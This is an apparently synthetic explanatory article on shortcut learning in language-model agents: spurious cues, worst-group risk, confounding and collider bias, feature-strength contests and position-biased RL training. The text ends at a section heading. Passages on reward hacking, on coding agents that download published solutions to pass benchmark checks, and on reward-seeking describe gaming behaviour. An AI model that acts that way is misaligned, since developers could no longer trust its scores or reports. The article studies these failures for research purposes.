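# Shortcut learning in language-model agents and the tests that expose it

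## What a shortcut is and why ordinary test scores miss it

A language-model agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a web search or a code interpreter, or by acting on some other environment. Training gives the agent a policy, a rule that maps its observations to its next action. Shortcut learning happens when the policy comes to depend on a surface feature that merely accompanied the right action in training. The agent does well as long as the feature still accompanies the right action and fails when it doesn't.

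Shortcut learning predates language-model agents. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) compares it to the case of a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's posture. Researchers' standard example came later, from an image classifier that recognizes cows on grass but misses them on a beach.

### A tag that goes with the need for a search

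Suppose a developer trains an agent on 1,000 tasks. Half need a web search because the answer is recent or obscure, and the agent can do the other half without one. Some tasks begin with the tag [REF], left over from assembling the dataset.

| | Needs a search | Needs no search |
|---|---|---|
| Carries [REF] | 475 | 25 |
| No tag | 25 | 475 |

The need for a search is the task-relevant feature because it makes searching the right action. The [REF] tag is a cue, a surface feature that correlates with the right action without making it right. Of the 500 tagged tasks, 95% need a search, compared with 5% of the 500 untagged tasks. This is a spurious correlation because the tag does not cause a task to need a search. For example, adding [REF] to an arithmetic problem does not mean that solving it requires a search.

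The policy "search when the task carries the tag" acts correctly on 475 tagged tasks and 475 untagged ones, or 95% of the 1,000. If the developer draws a test from the same source, the proportions will be the same apart from sampling noise, so the policy will score about 95% there too. It scores 50% on a test with 250 tasks in each of the four cells, and zero on conflict cases, where the tag and the need call for different actions. A shortcut is a rule like this one, which relies on a cue, works on data like the training data, and fails when the cue no longer predicts the correct action.

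The policy "search when the task needs it" would score 100% on all these tests. An agent that follows this policy but errs at random on one task in twenty also scores 95% on the ordinary test, and it scores 95% on the conflict cases too. A larger ordinary test would only measure the same 95% more precisely, so the overall scores still wouldn't distinguish the two agents. Sorting the errors by tag would show the difference, but someone would first have to suspect the tag.

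The scores so far were based on whether the agent took the right action. Many tests grade only the final answer, which hides more of the agent's mistakes. Suppose that a needless search does no harm and that skipping a needed one always produces a wrong answer. The agent then loses points only on the 25 untagged tasks that need a search, and its score on the ordinary test rises to 97.5%. It gets full marks on the tagged tasks that need no search, even though it searches needlessly on every one.

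Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, found this pattern in a real agent. They put a very similar tag, [REFERENCE], on the factual half of a training set and left the mathematical half untagged. After training, the agent searched the web on 9.5% of mathematics test problems when they carried the tag and on 1.8% of the same problems when they did not. Its accuracy was 56.4% with the tag and 57.8% without, a difference too small to stand out in a results table. The change is visible only in the trajectory, the full sequence of observations, reasoning and actions in a run.

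Their definition of a spurious tool choice has two conditions. The cue must raise the probability of choosing the tool well above what the task alone would warrant, and the tool must bring no advantage on that task. They measure the first condition by subtraction:

$$\text{cue effect} = \hat{\pi}(\text{tool} \mid \text{task with cue}) - \hat{\pi}(\text{tool} \mid \text{task without cue})$$

Here $\hat{\pi}$ is the observed rate at which the agent picks the tool. In the mathematics test the cue effect is 7.7 percentage points. It would be 100 points for an agent following "search when tagged" and zero for one following "search when needed".

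### Average risk and worst-group risk

The gap between the ordinary test and the conflict cases has a standard formulation, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied to neural networks. Divide the cases into groups, one for each combination of right answer and cue; the four cells of the table are such groups. Let $p_g$ be the share of cases in group $g$ and $R_g$ the expected loss there. If a wrong action costs 1 and a right one 0, $R_g$ is simply the error rate. Then

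$$R_{\text{avg}} = \sum_g p_g R_g, \qquad R_{\text{max}} = \max_g R_g .$$

For "search when tagged" the error rate is 0 in the two large cells and 1 in the two small ones:

$$R_{\text{avg}} = 0.475 \times 0 + 0.025 \times 1 + 0.025 \times 1 + 0.475 \times 0 = 0.05, \qquad R_{\text{max}} = 1 .$$

The agent with random slips has an average risk of 0.05 and a worst-group risk of 0.05. The other agent has the same average risk, but its worst-group risk is at the opposite end of the scale.

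Average risk also depends on the mix of cases. When the groups are equal in size, the shortcut's average risk becomes 0.5, while its worst-group risk stays at 1. Sagawa and colleagues justify using worst-group risk by assuming that the cases met in use could be any mix of the groups. Average risk is linear in the groups' shares, so it is highest when every case comes from the group with the highest risk.

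Their own measurements come from 2019 image and text classifiers and are now dated, but one result is still relevant. They built a dataset named Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto water or land backgrounds, so that only 56 of 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard network reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% in the worst group. On the *training* images, the same network was almost perfect in every group. It had fitted the exceptions individually, which did not help it with new ones. An agent could likewise fit all 50 exceptions to the [REF] rule and show no error in training. Worst-group risk is therefore informative only when it is measured on cases that were not in training and the groups are well chosen.

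### Four classes of decision rule

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses nested classes of rules to explain why fitting the training data does not determine which rule a model learns. The [REF] example gives a rule for each class.

1. All possible decision rules, most of which solve nothing. "Always search" is right on 500 of the 1,000 training tasks.
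2. Rules that fit the training data. A lookup table with the right action for each of the 1,000 tasks fits perfectly and is useless on task 1,001.
3. Rules that also pass a test drawn independently from the same distribution, in the jargon an i.i.d. test. "Search when tagged" belongs here, if one accepts 95% as a pass.
4. The intended rule, "search when needed", which also holds up on tests that differ systematically from the training data.

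A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data and on test data like it, but fails when conditions change. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem, telling stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the problem: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three work on any test set with the same layout. The small network they trained had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the shapes around.

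Only the 50 conflict cases in the [REF] data distinguish the rule based on the need from the rule based on the tag. Without them, the remaining 950 tasks form a confounded set, in which the cue and the task-relevant feature always occur together, so both rules are right every time. If the agent learns one rule rather than the other from this set, the reason is how it learns or what it learned earlier.

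The fourth class depends on somebody's intention, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined how 287 machine-learning papers use the word "spurious". Only 4% relied on the statistical meaning, a correlation without causation. Far more called a correlation spurious because it fails to generalize to new data (44%) or is irrelevant to the task (36%), and a paper could count toward both figures. A correlation can be spurious by one criterion and not by another. The range of the tides and the brightness of the night sky are correlated because the phase of the moon drives both. Neither causes the other, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but a model could use one to predict the other for centuries.

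Likewise, following the [REF] tag might be sensible engineering if a dependable triage system set it on every task the agent would ever meet. Following the tag counts as a shortcut because the developer wants the agent to search when a task requires it, and expects to use the agent on tasks where the tag doesn't match that need.

### Three ways to get the same table

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. At least three such graphs could produce the [REF] table, and none has an arrow between the tag and the need.

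In the first graph, a common cause, or confounder, has one arrow to the tag and one to the need. Suppose the developer took tasks from two websites. One tags most of its pages and attracts reference questions that need looking up, while the other does neither. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, use the same structure to explain why people with more bookshelves have less gum disease. Social and economic position affects both, so buying a shelf would not improve anyone's gums. If the data record the website, the developer can compare tagged and untagged tasks from the same site. The association should then disappear, provided each site has some tasks of both kinds.

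The second graph has the same arrows, but nobody recorded the website. The developer sees a strong association between tag and need but can't split the data by website. More tasks from the same two sites would only make the association look more reliable.

In the third graph, the arrows run the other way, from the tag and the need to a third variable, whether a task gets into the dataset. In an example with 1,900 candidate tasks, each cell starts with 475, so tag and need are unrelated. Reviewers then discard tasks whose tag looks like a mistake. They keep every task in which tag and need agree and one in nineteen of the rest, which leaves 475, 25, 25 and 475. The filter creates the entire association between tag and need. Statisticians call this collider bias because the two arrows collide at the variable that selection depends on. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational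 data* explains that analysts can be misled by failing to condition on a confounder or by conditioning on a collider. Analyzing a dataset always means conditioning on its entry rule, because the dataset contains only the tasks that were let in.

McMilin (2022), in *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models*, gives an example from ordinary training text. People born in 1801 were about as likely to be female as male, but those with a Wikipedia page were not, because the chance of having a page depended on both gender and period. McMilin gave BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models, sentences like "in 1953, someone was a teenager" with the pronoun blanked out. The predicted gender shifted with the year, though the sentences gave no information about gender.

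Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, show that the difference between the graphs matters for training. A penalty that discourages reliance on the cue under a common cause can fail under selection, or discard useful information. Testing is easier, because assigning the tag by coin toss cuts every arrow that leads into it, as random assignment does in a clinical trial. The tag then has no relation to the need, whichever graph produced the original data. Writing each task twice, once with the tag and once without, produces a counterfactual pair, meaning two versions of one case that differ in a single chosen feature.

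### Features to ignore and features to read in context

[REF] is an easy cue to judge because the agent should never use it, but most words are harder to judge. Joshi, Pan and He (2022) argue in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that researchers had used "spurious" for two different kinds of feature. One kind has no bearing on the right answer, such as the director's name when the task is to say whether a film review is favorable. The other kind, such as the word "not", has an effect that depends on the words around it.

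They separate the two with a pair of probabilities. Write $y$ for the label (here, the right action) and $c$ for the rest of the text. Let $Y_{\text{with}}$ be the label that the text has when the feature is in it, and $Y_{\text{without}}$ the label that it has when something else stands in the feature's place. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were different:

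$$\text{PN} = P\big(Y_{\text{without}} \neq y \mid \text{feature present},\ c,\ Y_{\text{with}} = y\big)$$

The probability of sufficiency is the chance that putting the feature into a text that lacks it would produce the label:

$$\text{PS} = P\big(Y_{\text{with}} = y \mid \text{feature absent},\ c,\ Y_{\text{without}} \neq y\big)$$

For [REF] both are zero, since adding or removing it never changes whether a task needs a search. The word "current", by contrast, is necessary in "Who is the current mayor of Lyon?", because the agent may well know the answer if "first" replaces it. It is not sufficient, because "What is the current value of seven factorial?" needs no search. An agent that ignored "current" would do worse, but the shortcut would be to search whenever the word appears, whatever the rest of the question.

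Joshi and colleagues tested the distinction on sentence pairs, where the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Their irrelevant feature was "!!" at the end of the second sentence, and their context-dependent feature was the share of words the two sentences have in common. For each feature, they split the pairs into two groups, balanced the labels within each group, trained a model on one group and tested it on the other. Switching groups made little difference with "!!". But models trained on pairs with high word overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap, even though overlap was uncorrelated with the label in their training data. Erasing word overlap from the model's internal representation also lowered accuracy a good deal, while erasing the punctuation lowered it only a little.

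Only an irrelevant feature should have no influence on the agent's action, and a tester can check this by changing the feature and seeing whether the action stays the same. An agent that correctly reads a context-dependent word such as "current" would fail that test. For such a word, the tester has to leave it in place, vary the rest of the question, and check whether the action changes as it should. This is harder to do cleanly, because every change to the context adds something new that the agent might get wrong for other reasons.

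### Reward hacking, memorized answers and lack of ability

Three other failures can look like a shortcut. One is reward hacking, which means obtaining a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts the cases into two overlapping kinds, those where the scoring is flawed and those where a bug or omission in the environment lets the agent bypass the challenge. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the result as good performance by a proxy reward and bad performance by the true one. The [REF] agent need not be hacking its reward. If the score grades each decision to search, the score is sound and the agent's 95% is legitimate. Its shortcut becomes a problem when the mix of tasks changes, whereas a reward hacker defeats the purpose of the score on the same tasks that earn it the reward.

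Shortcut learning and reward hacking overlap. If the reward score covers only final answers, an agent isn't penalized for needless searches, and this flaw in the reward helps the shortcut persist. Reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training, can also take shortcuts. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) lists length and formatting among the cues that reward models wrongly treat as signs of quality. A language model that learns to pad its answers for such a grader is hacking the reward by exploiting the grader's shortcut. *BAITBENCH* (2026) deliberately creates this overlap by including data features that raise a public score but are absent from held-out data.

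Usage is not settled either. *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) uses "agentic shortcutting" for coding agents that pass a benchmark's checks by, for instance, downloading the published solution, which is reward hacking in the terms used here. Goal misgeneralization is closer to a shortcut. It is the competent pursuit, in new conditions, of a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. For example, a game-playing agent that always found a coin at the end of the level in training still runs to the end when the coin is elsewhere, leaving it behind.

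Models can also score well because they memorized answers to test items that were in their training data, either exactly or as close copies. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a check in which testers hide one of the options in a published multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in. Leading commercial models succeed far more often than they would by chance. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treats such contamination and shortcut learning as separate causes of high scores. Replacing the test with fresh tasks from the same source exposes memorization, because a memorized answer helps with only one item, but it doesn't expose a shortcut, which works on any new task that contains the cue.

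The [REF] example shows what to expect in the pure cases, if the score grades the decision to search:

| Policy | Published test | New tasks, same source | New tasks, equal cells | New conflict cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search when needed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Search when tagged | 95% | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Recall the published answers, otherwise toss a coin | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
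| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last row shows an agent that cannot tell which tasks need a search. It does badly everywhere, whereas an agent using the shortcut does far worse than chance on conflict cases, which requires a systematic rule. Real agents seldom follow one rule consistently. One that follows the need on half its tasks and the tag on the other half would score 50% on conflict cases, the same as the coin. It would differ from the coin by scoring 100% where tag and need agree, so a tester needs both figures.

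Even then, the comparison can mislead if the conflict cases are harder for some unrelated reason. Joshi and colleagues found an example in HANS, a widely used set of sentence pairs that share nearly all their words, although in half of them the second sentence does not follow from the first. RoBERTa-large got 56.2% of those non-following pairs right, compared with 93.6% of the non-following pairs with similarly high overlap in its ordinary evaluation data. The HANS pairs also require understanding passive constructions and adverbs such as "probably", which were rare in the training data, so some of the drop may come from unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on word overlap. With an irrelevant cue like [REF], a tester can avoid most of this difficulty by adding only the tag to tasks that the agent already handles correctly without it.

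## How training comes to favor the surface cue

Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly its outputs fit the training examples. On the 950 tasks where the [REF] tag and the need for a search go together, "search when tagged" and "search when needed" produce the same actions, so they can have the same loss. The rule the model learns depends on the path training takes, which depends heavily on how easily the model can extract each feature from the text.

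### Two rules with the same loss

A model with two adjustable weights is enough to show the problem. Let $t$ be +1 for a tagged task and −1 for an untagged one. Let $n$ be +1 if the task needs a search and −1 if it doesn't, and let $y$ be the right action, with +1 for searching. The two features need not be equally prominent inside the model, so write $a$ for the size of the signal from the tag and $b$ for the size of the signal from the need. The model searches when its score is positive:

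$$s = u\,a\,t + v\,b\,n$$

Training sets the weights $u$ and $v$ by lowering the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-ys})$. On the confounded set $t$, $n$ and $y$ are always equal, so the loss becomes

$$L = \log\!\big(1+e^{-(ua+vb)}\big).$$

The loss depends only on the sum $ua+vb$, so a model that relies entirely on the tag can have exactly the same loss as one that relies entirely on the need. More tasks of the same kind would not distinguish them.

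Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, still favors one of them. It changes each weight in proportion to that weight's effect on the loss, which is proportional to $a$ for the tag and $b$ for the need. If both weights start at zero, they become $u = ka$ and $v = kb$, where $k$ grows during training. On an untagged task that needs a search, the score is $k(b^2 - a^2)$. If $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, this is $-8k$, so the model doesn't search, and longer training makes it more confident in this wrong action.

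In the full set of 1,000 tasks, the need is a better predictor than the tag because of the 50 conflict cases, but the tag can still contribute more to the score early in training. The average of $yt$ is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, while the average of $yn$ is 1. The first training step therefore raises the tag's contribution in proportion to $0.9a^2$ and the need's in proportion to $b^2$. With the same signal sizes as before, the tag's increase is 8.1 times the need's. The tag's increase is the larger one whenever its signal is more than about 5% larger than the need's.

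How well a feature predicts the right action is separate from how easily a model can extract it. A fixed string is easy to extract. But whether a search is needed depends on how recent or obscure the answer is and on what the model already knows, so the model has to combine many signals to estimate it.

A network also tends to keep relying on the cue it learns first. As using the tag lowers the loss on most tasks, the gradients from those tasks shrink, leaving little pressure to learn the need. Pezeshki and colleagues studied this effect in 2021 under the name gradient starvation. The conflict cases still produce some loss, but a large network can remove it by memorizing them one by one, as the Waterbirds network did with its exceptions.

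Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to settle on the simplest feature that predicts the label, even when other features predict it equally well. Hermann and Lampinen observed it in early experiments with pairs of redundant features, where networks relied on the feature that was easier to decode. Other researchers found that the intended feature can often still be read from a network's internal activations even when the output follows the surface cue. Most of this early work used image models.

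### A ranking of 37 text features

In 2026, researchers tried to predict which of two competing features a language model would learn. They defined 37 features with two values each, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, confident or hedged, and true or false. Some were marks that a program inserted, such as the random string "xq7#Kp2v".

Each contest between two features used a two-by-two grid. For language and code, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to answer X for Spanish code and Y for English prose. This training set was confounded because either feature alone predicted the answer. The researchers then tested the model on the other two cells, Spanish prose and English code, where the features call for different answers, and found that it had learned to classify by language.

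Of the 666 possible pairs of features, 663 gave usable grids. The researchers trained on each of these pairs twice, reversing the correlation the second time, for a total of 1,326 contests. For example, one contest set Spanish code against English prose, and another set Spanish prose against English code. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that they had the intended features. Both classes drew on the same pool of topics, so topic could not be used to tell them apart.

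To score a contest between features $A$ and $B$, the researchers averaged the log-odds of the answer that $A$ calls for over the two held-out cells. The result, $d(A,B)$, is positive if the model follows $A$ and negative if it follows $B$. They then looked for a single strength $s$ for each feature such that

$$d(A,B) \approx s_A - s_B .$$

The strengths work much like Elo ratings in chess, where each player has one number and the expected margin depends on the difference between two players' numbers. The researchers fitted the strengths to all pairs but one, then used them to predict the winner of the remaining pair. The predictions were correct for 92.4% of pairs under fine-tuning, which here meant updating all the model's weights, and for 96.5% under linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations of an unchanged model. Passage length predicted the winner about as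 well as chance.

Language and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features, while lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one contest, the training data paired emotional language with falsehood and neutral language with truth. The test passage claimed, in neutral language, that underground clockwork engines cause the ocean tides. Every sentence in it was false, but the model classified it by tone, with log-odds of 5.6, or about 270 to 1.

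Making a losing feature more blatant, such as by turning every sentence into a dramatic lie, shifted the fine-tuned model's log-odds by only 3.7 units on average. This reversed 58% of the near ties, but not the clear contests, where the gaps were 10 to 30 units. Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model, gave more weight to all the safety-related features after fine-tuning, especially harmfulness.

The researchers could largely explain the ranking for probes. A probe trained on one diagonal points roughly along the sum of the two features' effects on the activations. When it scores a conflict case, the cross terms cancel and leave the squared size of one effect minus the squared size of the other, as in the two-weight model above. Fine-tuning followed this rule less closely. Inserted marks, especially, were stronger than their effect on the average activations suggested, which is relevant to a tag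 like [REF].

Assigning each feature a single strength also leaves some results unexplained. When the researchers paired confidence with a happy mood, the fine-tuned model learned mood, but when they paired confidence with a sad mood, it learned confidence. When two features were nearly equal in strength, about 40% of training runs produced a model that used neither feature and gave the same answer to almost every passage.

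These tests measured only classification, but an agent also has to act. In a smaller set of experiments with 21 features, the researchers trained the model to behave differently on the two classes, for example to be truthful on one and to lie on the other. In well-separated pairs, its behavior always followed the feature it had favored in classification. The researchers suggest that an agent may similarly learn to hack whenever a task looks like a cybersecurity challenge if instructions to hack appear only in such challenges during training.

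The researchers think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong, though they put about 80% on the overall story. A human came up with the experiments, but AI tools (an automated research system and the coding agent Claude Code) did much of the work of running them, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers worry most about the generated passages, which they only spot-checked. The high prediction rates don't rule out a problem there, because if Haiku wrote unconvincing lies, for example, lying would look weak in every contest and the strengths would still predict the winners well. The tests with more blatant passages, which covered 33 of the 37 features, make this explanation less likely, because the clear contests kept the same winners.

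### A correct reward when the answer is always A

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A reward can be correct on every example and still reinforce a shortcut as much as the intended rule. In the standard illustration, described by Langosco and colleagues in 2022, a game-playing agent ran to the end of the level even when the coin was elsewhere. During training the coin was always at the end, so the agent earned the same correct rewards whether it was learning to reach the coin or the end of the level.

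Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a language-model version of this case in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned grade-school math problems into multiple-choice questions with four options and made two training sets from the same 1,266 questions. The correct option was in a random position in one set and was always option A in the other. The reward was factually correct in both. The test used 135 new problems with the correct option in random positions.

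They trained models from three families with GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a model samples eight answers and five choose A, two after sound arithmetic and three after a mistake. In the always-A set, all five earn the same reward for correctness, so training makes all five more likely. Once all eight answers choose A, their correctness scores are equal, so that reward does not push the model to fix its arithmetic.

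Qwen2.5-1.5B reached about 67% accuracy after training on shuffled positions and chose A on 33% of the test questions. After always-A training, its accuracy was about 26%, roughly chance, and it chose A on 99% of the questions. Llama 3.1-8B reached 82% accuracy with shuffled training and 31% with always-A training, and its share of A answers rose from 26% to 94%.

The larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy and rarely fell back on A, despite receiving the same reward. One possible reason is that a model that already solves most of the problems gives few wrong answers for training to correct, so the shortcut can earn it little extra reward. This can't be the whole explanation, given how far Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell. Mishra and colleagues conclude that size alone does not determine which models are susceptible.

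The order of the training stages may have helped the models learn the shortcut. The models answered with a letter alone in the first stage, gave the letter before their reasoning in the second, and reasoned first only in the third. In the first two stages, a model had to choose before it could write out the arithmetic, which made "choose A" much easier to learn than solving the problem. The experiment had no comparison run that began with reasoning, so the size of this effect is unknown.

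Many of the wrong answers came after correct reasoning. In one problem, juice box A costs $4, box B costs $5 more than A, and box C costs $7 more than A. The model worked out that B costs $9 and C costs $11, correctly found that they differ by $2, and then chose option A, which was 3, instead of the correct option, D.

Mishra and colleagues call this reasoning-answer decoupling and report it as the share of all test questions where the reasoning reaches the correct answer but the model selects a wrong option. They measured it with a numeric check, which compares the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer, and with another language model, which judges whether the reasoning supports the correct solution. The table gives averages over training runs, with the numeric check first and the judge second.

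| Model | Shuffled training | Always-A training | Always-A, then shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% / 11.4% | 28.6% / 42.7% | 17.8% / 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% / 5.7% | 19.3% / 65.9% | 0.0% / 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% / 2.5% | 1.7% / 5.4% | 0.0% / 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5% / 2.2% | 15.6% / 29.1% | 1.2% / 11.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.7% / 31.1% | 9.9% / 26.9% | 5.4% / 28.6% |

Both measures show that decoupling rose in the first two Qwen models and in Llama 3.1-8B, but by very different amounts. A model that always chooses A gets about three quarters of the shuffled questions wrong. If Qwen2.5-3B always chose A, the judge's figure would imply that it reasoned correctly on almost nine in ten of its wrong answers, while the numeric check would imply about one in four. The judge also found 31.1% decoupling in Gemma 3 1B after shuffled training, where no position shortcut was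 available. The judge's figures are therefore more useful as comparisons with shuffled training than as absolute rates.

The preference for A also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about biology, computer science, logic, management and chemistry, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered A an average of 27% of the time after shuffled training and 77% after always-A training. On a question about choosing a career, the same model chose killing people for money (option A) over honest work (option B) in 84% of 50 samples. When the researchers swapped the options, it never chose killing, so it was following the position rather than the content. This result comes from a single prompt, and most of the larger models almost never chose the harmful option.

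The researchers then trained the always-A models for 200 more steps with shuffled positions. Qwen2.5-3B recovered almost completely on the decoupling measures. Two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the questions from other subjects, and on the career question the model still chose the harmful option 70% of the time when that option came first. A developer who checked only math accuracy could have missed the shortcut that remained in some models.

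These are small models by the standards of late 2026, and they answered single questions without tools. The cue was also perfectly reliable in training, and a weaker correlation might have a smaller effect.

### Training methods and training order

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares three alternatives to reinforcement learning for adapting a language model after its initial training, using Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to reproduce good responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from responses marked as good or bad.

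The researchers built two versions of each of nine training sets, one with a spurious pattern in 10% of the examples and the other with it in 90%. Some patterns were irrelevant cues, such as a date in every correct answer. Others narrowed the data, for instance by making "no answer" the preferred response every time. The table shows average accuracy at 10% and then at 90% for five of the nine sets.

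| Pattern in the training data | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math: certain words in correct solutions | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Math: correct answers all between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Documents: a date in correct answers | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Documents: answer in the last 70% of the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
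| Documents: "no answer" always preferred | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

Shuieh and colleagues describe SFT as stronger on documents and the preference methods as stronger on math. Most of the accuracy levels fit this description, but SFT's accuracy also fell by far the most, from 46.5% to 10.8%, when "no answer" was always preferred. This is probably because SFT trains the model to copy the preferred response directly, so the model learns to refuse when nearly all the examples are refusals.

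The irrelevant words and dates hardly affected accuracy under any method, but this does not show that the models ignored them. A model could add a needless date to every answer and still be marked correct, just as the [REF] agent could make needless searches without losing points. The experiment also had no training set without the pattern, so it cannot show how much harm the 10% version had already done.

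Training order may also matter, since language models usually go through several stages of training. Brown and Young studied this in a much simpler setting in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using image-based agents that move through small mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object of a certain color and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents then went through a second stage with a different object.

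The researchers trained 108 agents in this way, plus another 190 with irrelevant objects in some of the mazes. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first. Nothing in training determined what the agents should do with two unfamiliar objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the others. Shape usually influenced the choices more than color, and preferences from the first stage often persisted through the second.

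Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises its value to a fixed target. In the simplest version, each feature's share of the increase is proportional to the square of its salience, meaning how strongly it drives learning. In the full version, training on one feature can also affect the value of another.

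Suppose the target is 1, shape has a salience of 2 and color has a salience of 1. Training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 0.8 and "red" a value of 0.2. If the second stage uses a black cross, the shape already gives it a value of 0.8, so training adds only 0.2, with 0.16 going to "cross" and 0.04 to "black". The agent still values red more than black, although its latest rewards all came from a black object. If it had trained on the black cross from the beginning, "black" would have had a value of 0.2.

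The model predicted the agents' choices better than the alternatives tested, including one based only on the last stage. But a version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, so order accounts for a fairly small part of the differences between agents. The researchers also trained each agent only once and used a single type of image network. Their results suggest a reason a language model might keep a cue it learned early through later training, as some of the math models kept the preference for A, but they do not show that the cause is the same.

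### Whether more varied data is a cure

More varied training data helps against a shortcut only if it weakens the link between the cue and the right action. The passages in the feature-strength experiments covered many topics, but the models still learned language instead of code because the two always occurred together. Similarly, adding tasks about medicine, law and sport to the [REF] data would not affect the shortcut if the tag matched the need in all of them.

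Conflict cases are more useful. When some were added to the feature-strength training data, with labels that followed the weaker feature, their effect depended on their number, not their percentage of the data [REF]. If this also holds for agents, ten times as much data from the same source could help, because it would contain, for example, 500 conflict cases instead of 50. A perfectly confounded dataset would contain no conflict cases at any size.

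The researchers also tried adding all of one cell of conflict cases to the training data and none of the other. This moved nearly every model toward the intended feature, but it gave the right result on the missing cell in only 69% of pairs. It usually failed if the cue was much stronger than the intended feature, and most failures involved safety-related behavior such as lying. Part of the difficulty is that the training data still fit more than one rule. If a developer adds tagged tasks that need no search but no untagged tasks that need one, "search when needed" and "search when needed and tagged" fit the data equally well. Training has to include both kinds of conflict case to rule out the second rule.

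More varied training may also encourage a different shortcut. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for how traits become more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will earn a high score and does that.

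Training on only a few environments could favor a surface cue because a rule that works in just one of them gets more practice. If 1,000 training episodes are split evenly over 10 environments, such a rule applies in 100 episodes. If they are split over 1,000 environments, it applies in only one. A strategy that works everywhere can benefit from all 1,000 episodes in both cases.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, makes a similar argument about reward-seeking. In each environment, let $p$ be the probability that the model reasons about the reward, $r$ its average reward when it does, and $\ell$ its average reward when it relies on skills specific to that environment. Its expected reward is

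$$R = p\,r + (1-p)\,\ell .$$

The derivative of $R$ with respect to $p$ is $r - \ell$, so training makes reward-seeking more common wherever it earns more reward than the local skills do. If reward-seeking carries over to other environments and the local skills don't, each new environment strengthens it everywhere. With enough environments, reward-seeking can then take over even if it was very rare at first. The rarer it was, the more environments this takes, and *Physics of RL* finds that the relationship is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot.

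The conclusion depends on the assumptions that reward-seeking earns more at the start and transfers well. Useful abilities such as arithmetic transfer too, so variety can also strengthen the intended skill. The toy model's author warns against taking its details too seriously and proposes testing them on language models in which researchers can measure the relevant quantities.

If a model learns to seek reward, adding conflict cases to its training becomes much harder. To correct an agent that searches whenever a task is tagged, a developer can add a tagged task that needs no search and reward the agent for not searching. But no training task can penalize a model for correctly predicting what will be rewarded, because the reward is what training reinforces. How often real training produces such models is still uncertain. Apollo Research and OpenAI measured an increase in reward-seeking, but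 vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce it in the open model Olmo 3.

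## Choosing tools and reading instructions by surface cues

An agent has to decide whether to call a tool and, if several are available, which one. Surface cues can influence both decisions, as well as how the agent reads its instructions and whether it agrees to act on them.

### What an agent reads before it calls a tool

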